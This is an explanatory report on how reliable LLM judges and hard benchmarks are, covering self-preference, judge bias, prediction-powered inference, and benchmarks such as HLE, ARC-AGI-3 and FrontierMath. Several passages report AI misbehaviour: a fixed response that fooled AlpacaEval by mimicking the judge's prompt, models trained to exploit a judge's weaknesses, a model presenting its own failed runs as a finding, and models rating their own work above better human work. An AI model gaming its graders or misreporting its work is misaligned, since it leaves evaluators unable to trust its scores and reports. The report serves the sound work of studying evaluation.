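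Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces judges' preference for their own answers. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. When Roytburg and colleagues used their control group, reasoning helped some judges but increased the self-preference of Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning on the instruction test.

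### Judges that make the same mistakes

Leaderboards often leave the judge's own model out of the ranking. This isn't enough if the judge also favours other models that resemble it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure of resemblance called CAPA. It asks how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracies would lead us to expect:

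κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models might each be 80% accurate on questions with four options. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is 0.42, where 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would and 1 means that they always agree. Unlike some older measures, CAPA doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement. It can also use the probabilities models assign to each option instead of only their final choices.

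Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. The models answered in their own words, and the judges had no answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Models that resemble an accurate judge tend to be accurate too, but the link remained after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

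Models seem to make more similar errors as they improve. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. On MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, errors were more similar in the more accurate groups. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this. Faulty answer keys may explain some of it, because two good models that give the same right answer appear to share a mistake when the key is wrong. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued.

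If judges make similar errors, adding more of them helps less than it seems. Suppose three judges each decide whether an answer is correct, and each is wrong 20% of the time. In one case, their errors are independent. In the other, a shared blind spot makes all three wrong on the same 10% of answers, and their remaining errors are independent.

| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
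| One judge is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| The majority is wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| All three agree | 52% | 73% |
| They are wrong when all three agree | 1.5% | 13.8% |

The judges with the blind spot agree more often than the independent judges, which makes them look more reliable, but their unanimous verdicts are wrong nine times as often. Adding more independent judges would bring the majority's error rate towards zero. If the judges have the blind spot, the rate can never fall below 10%, even if the judges that agree best with the rest are given more weight, as Xu and colleagues do.

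Mixed panels of judges still help. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of judges from five model families was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Most of the benefit came from including good judges, and less from mixing families.

A panel can also be unfair to companies whose models aren't on it. Suppose every judge picks a model from its own family 60% of the time against an equally good rival. With a single judge, this bias gives its family a lead of 70 Elo points. If an evaluator draws each judge at random from three families, as Artificial Analysis does for AA-Briefcase, the advantages cancel out between those families. But a model from any of the three still beats an equally good model from a fourth company 53% of the time, which gives it an apparent lead of 23 points.

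### Models that learned from the judge

Developers often train a new model, the student, on text written by an existing one. If the existing model later acts as a judge, the student's answers may resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines cases where the judge is the same model that wrote the training data, where one of the two is derived from the other, and where both belong to the same family. In experiments with several models and benchmarks, judges favoured students related to them in these ways. The paper describes this bias as harder to detect than earlier ones. An evaluator who removes the judge's own model from the ranking may not think to remove its student, which has a different name and often a different developer.

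In the medical rankings, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues note that this average includes each judge's own answers, so it doesn't directly separate favour for a judge's own answer from favour for its sibling's. Combining it with the 1.22 positions for own answers suggests that judges ranked their own answer about 1.4 positions higher, and their sibling's about 1.2 positions higher, than judges from other families did. The siblings probably share training methods and data, though we can't tell from the rankings which similarity matters.

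Evaluators can use a judge from an unrelated model family, or check whether a model scores much higher with one judge than with others. Both would be easier if developers disclosed which models wrote their training data. But if most developers train on text from the same few models, there may be no unrelated judge.

### Answers written to please the judge

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, October 2024) showed that a "model" that gave the same fixed response to every instruction could reach a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval. The response ignored the instructions and imitated the format of the judge model's own prompt, which caused the judge to misidentify what it was supposed to compare.

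AlpacaEval was easy to fool because it relied on one judge with a public prompt. Newer designs are harder to fool this way. AA-Briefcase, for example, has private tasks, several judges and a rubric whose specific criteria a fixed response would mostly fail. The result is therefore weak evidence about today's leading evaluations, but it shows that a high win rate alone doesn't prove that a model did the task.

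Subtler weaknesses remain. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers got high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. A developer can exploit such a weakness without cheating. If training rewards a model for a judge's approval, the model will learn to produce whatever earns that approval, including long answers and a confident tone. Zhou's experiments, described earlier, raised a judge's approval this way without raising accuracy. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make the problem worse when a model learns from its own verdicts, but they have not tested this.

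Using different judges for training and evaluation helps, unless the judges share weaknesses. Including some tasks with known answers is a more direct safeguard. If the judge rates a new model higher on these tasks but the model's accuracy hasn't improved, the model has probably learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Can old judges assess new models?

A judge may become less reliable as models change, even if no one games it. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters to tell the right answer from the wrong one in a pair. As in JudgeBench, both answers in a pair came from the same model.

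Judges trained on older, weaker models' answers to competition mathematics problems were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Part of this drop may be because the newer answers are harder to judge. Testing judges on the same newer answers controls for that difficulty, and those trained on newer models' answers still did 0.3 to 7.6 points better than those trained on older models' answers. They also remained useful for older answers, where their accuracy changed by −3.3 to +2.1 points. Continuing to train an old judge on new answers gave much of the benefit of training one from scratch.

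Most of the judges also did worse on problems that were not in their training data, by up to 10.2 points. The study used small specialised judges and models released up to March 2025. The large general-purpose models that most leaderboards use as judges may age differently. An evaluator who replaces a judge should have the new one regrade the old outputs. Otherwise, a change in the ratings could come from either the models or the judge.

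### Correcting verdicts with a few true labels

None of these remedies shows how large a judge's remaining bias is. Human spot checks can, if experts label a random sample of answers. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of 10,000 answers from a model. Experts then check another 400, of which the judge accepts 86% and the experts only 80%. The judge is 6 points too generous on this sample, so the corrected score is 79%. In general,

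corrected score = judge's average on the large set + (experts' average − judge's average on the small set)

This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives an estimate that is right on average however biased the judge is. Its precision depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. If the judge wrongly accepts 8% of the answers and wrongly rejects 2%, the standard error is 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for the 400 expert labels alone. Matching that precision with expert labels alone would take about 230 more of them. Having the judge mark a million answers instead of 10,000 would hardly help, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 expert-labelled answers.

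Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how large the saving can be. Even with unlimited verdicts and the best possible correction, a judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

τ = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. The main theorem concerns a judge whose verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. In that case, ρ² is at most ½ and τ at most 2. The judge can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

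An example shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge makes 10 mistakes in its 100 verdicts. The judge is most useful if it catches all 10 wrong answers and its 10 mistakes are all false alarms. It then rejects 20 answers, 10 of which are right. We can learn from the judge's cheap verdicts that it rejects 20% of answers, but each rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and only an expert can settle which.

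Without the judge, the variance of a single label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, only the rejected fifth of the answers remain uncertain, and half of those are right, so the average variance across all answers is 0.2 × ½ × ½ = 0.05. Each label with the judge is therefore worth 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 labels without it. If the model and the judge are both right 99% of the time, the factor is 1.98, and it approaches 2 as their accuracy approaches 100%.

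The proof shows that no other arrangement does better. It expresses ρ² in terms of the judge's accuracy, the model's lead over the judge and the share of wrong answers the judge catches, then checks every point where ρ² could reach its maximum. A judge that catches none of the wrong answers is far less useful, with a factor of at most 1.125. The judge catches none if the new model is right wherever the judge is right and on some other questions too, because the judge then shares all of the new model's mistakes.

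The theorem makes several assumptions:

- **Labels and verdicts are yes or no.** If the judge gives probabilities instead, a similar limit of 2 applies to prediction-powered inference.
- **Experts label a random sample.** Choosing answers more cleverly could save more.
- **The correction uses only labels and verdicts.** It doesn't model how particular questions affect the judge.
- **The judge is no more accurate than the model.** If it makes half as many errors as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

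The last assumption matters most. It is realistic for a new frontier model on tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. A judge can save far more when an answer is much easier to check than to produce.

In practice, the savings were smaller than the limit. On MMLU and MT-Bench, the estimated factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often far below 2 on MMLU. Dorner and colleagues also reviewed earlier uses of the method and found that it rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%. At 50%, an evaluator who would otherwise need 600 labels would still need about 400. That saving is useful when a label takes an expert an hour, but experts are still needed, and they have to label answers from each new model because a judge's bias can differ from one model to the next.

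### Why a weak judge can still rank models

The theorem is about estimating a model's score, while Remeli and Hardt found that weak judges can often rank models correctly. The two results are compatible because a ranking doesn't require accurate scores. If a judge gives every model 6 points too many, all the scores are wrong but the order is right.

Dorner and colleagues demonstrated this on MMLU by scoring models on their agreement with a simulated judge, which gave the correct answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. On questions with four options, a model with 90% accuracy would score about 55% and a model with 80% accuracy about 51%. These scores are far too low to be estimates of accuracy, but the ranking of the models was almost perfect because the judge's errors, though frequent, did not depend on which model it was grading.

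A more accurate judge can produce a worse ranking if its errors depend on the model it is grading. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. When a model and the judge are both wrong, they give the same answer, because there are only two options. A therefore agrees with the judge on 95 questions and B on only 85, so the judge ranks A first even though B is more accurate. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever all the models are right on every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right. The effect is weaker with real models, but when Llama 3 70B's answers were used as the key for MMLU, the ten best models were still ranked badly out of order, even though 79% of the answers were correct.

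Remeli and Hardt's judges had an easier task, because they compared answers directly and most of the models differed widely in ability. Even if a judge grades 99% of each model's answers correctly, its errors could raise one model's score by a point and lower another's by a point, hiding a true gap of up to 2 points between close competitors.

Experts can test whether a judge treats two models equally by labelling answers from both. With 400 labels for each model and the disagreement rates in the earlier example, the difference between the judge's biases toward the two models has a standard error of 2.2 points. A spot check this size would reveal a difference of 10 points, but it can't confirm a lead of one or two points.

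## How are harder tests designed?

Models' scores are further apart on harder tasks, so evaluators don't have to detect leads of one or two points. Harder tests come in five main designs.

| Design | Example | What decides the score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer key | Selecting for difficulty also selects wrong keys |
| Unfamiliar tasks | ARC-AGI-3 | Rules of a game | Scores depend heavily on the test setup |
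| Unsolved problems | FrontierMath Erdős | Proof checker or program | Most models score zero |
| Real work | Epoch AI's own tasks | Human graders with a rubric | Slow grading, few tasks |
| Changing tests | HLE-Rolling | Answer key | Scores from different dates aren't comparable |

### Expert questions: Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. The accompanying paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), presents it as the last closed-ended academic test that models will need. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

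Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page describes how the organisers chose the questions:

1. **Model filter.** Several frontier models tried each question. A short-answer question passed only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than guessing. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed.
2. **Human review.** Reviewers with graduate degrees scored the questions and suggested improvements. Organisers and experts then approved 2,700 public questions and a further private set.
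3. **Clean-up.** Until March 2025, the organisers ran a bounty programme for errors. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. The final exam has 2,500 questions.

When the exam launched, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 9.1%. Within weeks, OpenAI's Deep Research, which can search the web, reached 26.6% (Nie, Liu and colleagues, *UQ*, 2025). The top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is now 54.8%, plus or minus 1.9 points. The next five models score between 44.3% and 46.5%, too close together to rank. The exam can therefore still distinguish the top model from the rest, which GPQA Diamond can't.

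The filter partly caused the low scores at launch. If a model answers some questions correctly half the time and gets one attempt at each, it will miss about half of them, and those pass the filter. When it tries them again, it will get about half right, so its score rises from zero although the model hasn't changed. A different model that is good at what the filtering models were bad at will score even higher. Early gains on a filtered test therefore overstate progress, though this can't explain a rise to 54.8%.

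HLE also records how confident models are in their answers. At launch, the tested models' stated confidence typically differed from their accuracy by more than 80 percentage points, because they were highly confident in nearly all their answers and most were wrong. The gap is now 39 points for the leading model and 20 for the model in second place. The second model gives fewer right answers, but its stated confidence is a better guide to which of them to trust.

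### Why filtering collects errors

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 5% have a wrong answer in the key. That makes 950 sound questions and 50 faulty ones. Models solve 70% of the sound questions, and the organisers remove those as too easy, which leaves 285. On a faulty question, a model that gives the right answer doesn't match the key, so the question looks hard and stays in. The filtered test has 335 questions, and 50 of them, or 15%, are faulty. If a share e of the candidates is faulty and models solve a share s of the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is

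e / ( e + (1 − e)(1 − s) )

This share grows as models improve.

| Share of sound questions that models solve | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 70% | 285 | 50 | 15% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

The same calculation roughly shows the problem HLE's reviewers had. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and all of those passed the filter, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent for review, or 27%. In practice a few would fail the filter, because a model's wrong answer sometimes matches the wrong key. The reviewers would still have had to catch most of the rest, on questions chosen to be at the limit of human knowledge.

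They apparently missed many. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for science, estimated that about 29% of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflict with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson, an element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, and too reactive to count as noble. It also pointed out that reviewers didn't have to fully verify a question's reasoning if doing so would take more than five minutes. The organisers' follow-up found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in these subjects. Disagreement doesn't prove the key is wrong, but both figures are several times the 5% in the example.

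If 18% of the whole exam were faulty, a solver that failed every faulty question could score at most about 82%, the noise ceiling. The leader is still 27 points below that, but 18 of the 45 points it is missing would come from faulty questions, so its score would already understate its knowledge.

The organisers responded with HLE-Rolling, a version they keep correcting with feedback from outside experts. On September 17, 2026, they also replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones from their reserve. Scale Labs describes HLE-Rolling as a version researchers can move to once models reach the original's noise ceiling. HLE-Diamond, the revised set in Artificial Analysis' index, is smaller than the original, so it can have better questions but gives less precise scores.

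Filtering has a drawback even when every answer in the key is correct. Nie and colleagues argue that questions written to defeat models become less relevant to what people want to know. Scale Labs also acknowledges that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions but not the ability to do research.

### Unfamiliar tasks: ARC-AGI-3

Another way to make a test hard is to use tasks that a model can't prepare for by reading. ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of small two-dimensional, turn-based puzzle games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying actions and seeing what changes, and then plan how to win. Each game's rules determine whether a level is solved, so there is no answer key that could contain errors.

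ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public before launch, and people solved every game. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with this baseline, and models aren't told this while playing. A score of 100% is therefore much better than the average person's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

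Frontier models scored under 1% in March. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. On the standard setup, ARC Prize measured its score at 70.3%.

The setups differ in what a model keeps between moves. In the standard setup, every model uses the same simple interface and keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning. When the record of the game gets too long, the model condenses it instead of losing the oldest part.

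In July, the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI found that keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both setups for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model's results also vary with how much it reasons before each move.

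| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory preserved, the model did better without reasoning than it did with maximum reasoning on the standard setup, where its score depends heavily on how well it writes notes to itself.

ARC Prize treats the two scores as measuring different things. The standard score compares models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapted score measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. OpenAI argues that this is closer to how people use its models, which seems right, and a customer would care more about the adapted score. But it is less suited to a strict comparison because the conditions can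 differ between models.

The choice of setup changes which model is ahead. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, almost 9 points above GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC Prize's main list, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 100%, and Fable 5.2 has 97.72%, presumably also from an adapted setup.

Comparing scores from different setups is worse. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the standard setup. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the outlet made this mistake too. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which is still a very large improvement.

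Models running on adapted setups saturated ARC-AGI-3 in about six months. GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the maximum score in early September, and ARC Prize now lists six models above 96%. Scores may have risen so quickly partly because the games give few intermediate scores. Once a frontier model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A test of this kind can therefore go from too hard to too easy within one or two generations of models.

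The test still separates the leading developers from the rest. No model from outside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has scored much above 10%, though some of those scores may come from the standard setup. ARC Prize also warns that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike real work.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Nie and colleagues built UQ from questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, whereas exam questions have to be ones that somebody can answer. They started with about 3 million questions from 80 sites, in subjects from mathematics to science fiction. They used rules on age, views and votes to cut these to 33,916, because a question that many people have read and nobody has answered for two years is probably hard. Two models then discarded questions that were vague or looked easy, which left 7,685, and human reviewers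 chose 500 of those.

The UQ questions are hard and somebody wanted the answers, but they have no answer key. Nie and colleagues use model judges to reject bad answers, then ask people to check the rest. They justify using model judges with a test on 500 HLE questions, where models improved faster at recognising right answers than at producing them. The best model passed the judges' screening on 15% of the UQ questions, and human reviewers have confirmed some of its answers.

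That 15% is not an accuracy score, because when right answers are rare, most of the answers the judges accept can be wrong. Suppose a model answers 5% of the questions correctly, and the judges accept 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. They would accept 14% of its answers, and only about a third of those would be right. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the judges as an aid to human review.

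In mathematics, a program can sometimes check the answers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* pages describe a collection called Open Problems, which includes only problems whose answers are very hard to find but easy to check. One of them asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Nobody had found one of this size. The number of ways to fill the grid has more than 100,000 digits, so trying them all is impossible. But a program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments, and if every pair agrees in 334 places, the grid is correct. The definition of the matrix serves as the ground truth, so the program can check an answer without a known solution to compare it with.

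In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally marked this problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

Checking answers by program restricts which mathematics a test can cover. A program can confirm that a proposed object has the right properties, but usually can't confirm that no such object exists. Most of the problems therefore require constructing something, often in number theory or combinatorics, and Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be unusually good at these. It guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept, so nobody knows the maximum score. It gives no percentage scores, and retires a problem once someone has solved it.

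The checking programs can also be wrong. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. Deciding who deserves credit is difficult too. Mathematicians who solved another of the problems said they couldn't clearly separate their own reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI first counted this as a human solution. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for solutions where AI was essential but did not work alone.

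### Erdős problems in Lean

A proof checker covers far more mathematics than programs written for single problems. Mathematicians write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and software checks that every step follows from the previous ones. Nobody needs to know the proof beforehand, or even whether the statement is true.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most significant and difficult from about 650 that were still open in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a Lean proof that the statement is true or false. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models tested, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

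Solving even one such problem is a remarkable result, but the test is too hard to rank these models well, just as a saturated test is too easy. Four of the five models are tied at zero, and GPT-6 Astra's lead of two problems wouldn't be statistically significant, since two models of equal ability would often differ by that much. The 95% Wilson interval for GPT-6 Astra's score runs from about 1% to 10%.

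The 3% score also depends on the official limit of $300 per problem. With more money and several attempts per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems, and each solution cost between $363 and $1,384. The extra work brought the total cost to more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

A model must use part of its budget to translate its proof into Lean. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, its ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model could therefore find a proof and still fail because it can't write it in Lean in time. A checker also verifies only the Lean statement it receives, so it wouldn't catch a mistake in translating the problem itself. AI translated 18 of the 68 problems into Lean, and Epoch AI warns that some of these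 translations may contain errors.

Besides ranking models, the test provides a fixed list of problems against which to count their successes. AI companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely say how many they tried. Epoch AI makes this argument for Open Problems, which it hopes will provide a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics, and the argument applies equally to the Erdős set.

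People and AI systems have solved 17 of the list's 68 open problems since August, according to Epoch AI. As of late October, no model it had tested had training data recent enough to include those solutions. Later models' training data will include them, so Epoch AI will be able to compare those models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended. The usable set will shrink, and the remaining problems will tend to be the hardest.

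### Real work, graded by hand

None of these designs shows whether a model can do a job. Epoch AI has been testing this on its own tasks, including designing charts, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Its staff grade a model's work against what they would require of an employee, whereas GDPval's graders compare it with an expert's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a score of 100% means Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

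The October round had six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues point out that someone who submitted such work would have to redo it, and that the missing 35% was often the hard part. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report could have passed this work.

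In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong then tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

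The 17-point gap is striking because the two models are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Benchmarks mostly use well-specified tasks whose answers a program can check, and the index can't measure differences in abilities that they don't test. In the October round, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. Two models could easily differ on tasks that need judgement even if they do equally well on clearly defined ones.

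Chance may also explain part of the gap. If the November round had about 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would be about 2.3 standard errors. That is fairly good evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at Epoch AI's work, but the true gap could be anywhere from a few points to more than 30. The result also reflects the standards of one small research organisation.

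Hong also found that the models rated their own output above better work by people. A model that rates its own chart above a human colleague's clearer one can't identify what to improve, and it can't replace the people who grade these tasks. There is less doubt about which work is better here than in studies of self-preference, because the organisation applies the same standard to its own employees.

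Grading by hand limits how many models and tasks a test can cover, but it makes saturation easy to interpret. A model that passes a task on this test has made part of somebody's job unnecessary, which is hard to say of a model that passes GPQA Diamond. For example, Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one attempt, and its staff now use AI to make such charts in their own work.

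### Starting with the hardest tasks

Hard tests take months to build, and models improve in the meantime. On the Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham recommends first trying a few of the harder tasks on a current model. If the model can already do them, the builders can drop the project before spending six months on it. He adds that if someone makes an honest effort for half a day to get a model to do a task and it still fails, that task is the start of a benchmark.

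Tom Adamczewski looks for kinds of task that can become harder without a change of format. In his test MirrorCode, a model must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. Evaluators can give both versions the same input and compare the outputs, so the original program provides the ground truth. The simplest originals are utilities of a few dozen lines, and in principle the format extends to the largest existing software projects. The test's builders don't need to know how to solve a task to set it, so they avoid much of the cost of writing expert questions. But the format covers only tasks with an exact specification, which is where models are strongest.

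### Tests that change

Evaluators can keep changing an existing test instead of building a new one each time. The simplest way is to regularly replace the questions with newer ones, because models can't have memorised questions that didn't exist when they were trained. OpenAI's newer set of software vulnerabilities showed in this way that a perfect score on ExploitBench was misleading.

Fresh questions solve only the problem of contamination. LiveBench has stagnated despite its regular updates, because new questions of the same kind don't distinguish between models that answer that kind equally well. Replacing questions also makes scores from different versions hard to compare. If a model scores 60% on the spring version and its successor 62% on the autumn version, the successor may be better or the questions may be easier. To find out, evaluators have to run the old model on the new questions,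 which is impossible once its developer has withdrawn it.

Adversarial collection makes the questions harder as well as newer. People write examples that a current model gets wrong, developers train a new model on them, and then people look for examples that the new one gets wrong. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced a platform for this. It cites an earlier dataset, Adversarial NLI, which was collected over several rounds and intended as a moving target that would never saturate. Models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and GPT-3 did barely better than chance.

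Like HLE's filter, the method collects examples whose recorded answers are wrong. An example counts as a success when the model's answer differs from the writer's, but sometimes the model is right. As models improve, writers' mistakes will account for a growing share of the models' apparent failures, unless other people check each example.

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) examines whether such rounds lead to steady progress. In its basic setting, each round adds examples that the current model gets wrong, and developers fit the next model to everything collected so far. The paper proves that models improve at first but that progress can stall after three rounds. Fitting a model to the whole collection guarantees only that it makes few mistakes on average, so the next model can learn the newest examples and get older ones wrong again. The guarantees are weaker still if people disagree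 about the right labels. A design that combines several such sequences guarantees more progress but is much more complicated to run.

The theorem shows only that progress can stall. It also assumes that developers train on the collected examples, whereas most current benchmarks are used only for testing. Frontier models have improved greatly without adversarial collection, by training on far more data than any such platform could gather. The theorem therefore gives reason to doubt that a benchmark that keeps changing will by itself keep producing better models, but it doesn't show that such a benchmark stops being useful for comparing them.

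## Which measurements have no fixed top score?

A percentage score stops at 100%, so evaluators who replace a saturated test usually have to start a new scale. Four kinds of measurement avoid this. Evaluators can have models compete under rules that decide the winner, measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, estimate difficulty from models' results on many benchmarks, or measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

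### Contests with rules

In a game between two models, opponents get harder to beat as models improve, and the rules determine who won. In August 2025, Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle launched Game Arena with a chess tournament between eight general-purpose language models. OpenAI's o3 won the final against xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none. Organisers can turn such results into Elo ratings, and a later model that beats o3 gets a higher rating on the same scale.

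Ratings have no maximum, but a game can still become too easy to separate strong players. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much better at everything else. Chess is much more complex, but the best specialised chess programs draw so often that tournament organisers make the programs start from unbalanced positions.

A chess rating also measures only chess. Specialised chess programs beat every human player but can't write a sentence. A language model that plays well without special training may do so because of a general ability to plan, but a high rating is much weaker evidence of that ability once developers start training their models on chess.

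One way to cover more skills is to have the models write the tasks. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), models write short programs and predict what each other's programs print. Running a program gives the correct answer, so the model that wrote it doesn't have to predict it correctly. In each of 50 rounds, every model writes one question and answers all the questions, including its own. A question counts only if its program runs without error, it has nine different wrong options, and it isn't too similar to the same model's earlier questions.

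Each model answers a question many times, with the options reshuffled, until the estimate of its success rate has a standard error below 5 points. The model with the higher success rate beats the other on that question, unless the gap is less than 5 points, which counts as a draw. A rating system called TrueSkill turns these results into a ranking. It resembles Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

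Weaker models were able to rank stronger ones. Gould and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku play the game, then gave the questions those models wrote to two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. The questions clearly separated the two stronger models, and the ranking hardly changed when those two joined the game and wrote their own questions. A weak model often fails as a judge on questions it can't answer, but here it sets the questions and a computer marks the answers.

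The models also tended to write questions that favored themselves. Gould and colleagues kept only the questions that the model that wrote them usually answered correctly. On these, four of the six models did better, relative to the other players, on their own questions than on any other model's, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to doing so. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no questions in this set because it didn't answer any of its own correctly often enough.

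The filter explains part of this result. If two models each get a random half of the questions right, and we keep only those the first model got right, the first scores 100% on them and the second scores 50%. The experiment shows that a model could favour itself by checking its questions first, but it is weak evidence that models do this on their own. Giving the models more information about earlier rounds barely affected the ranking, which also suggests that they weren't playing very strategically.

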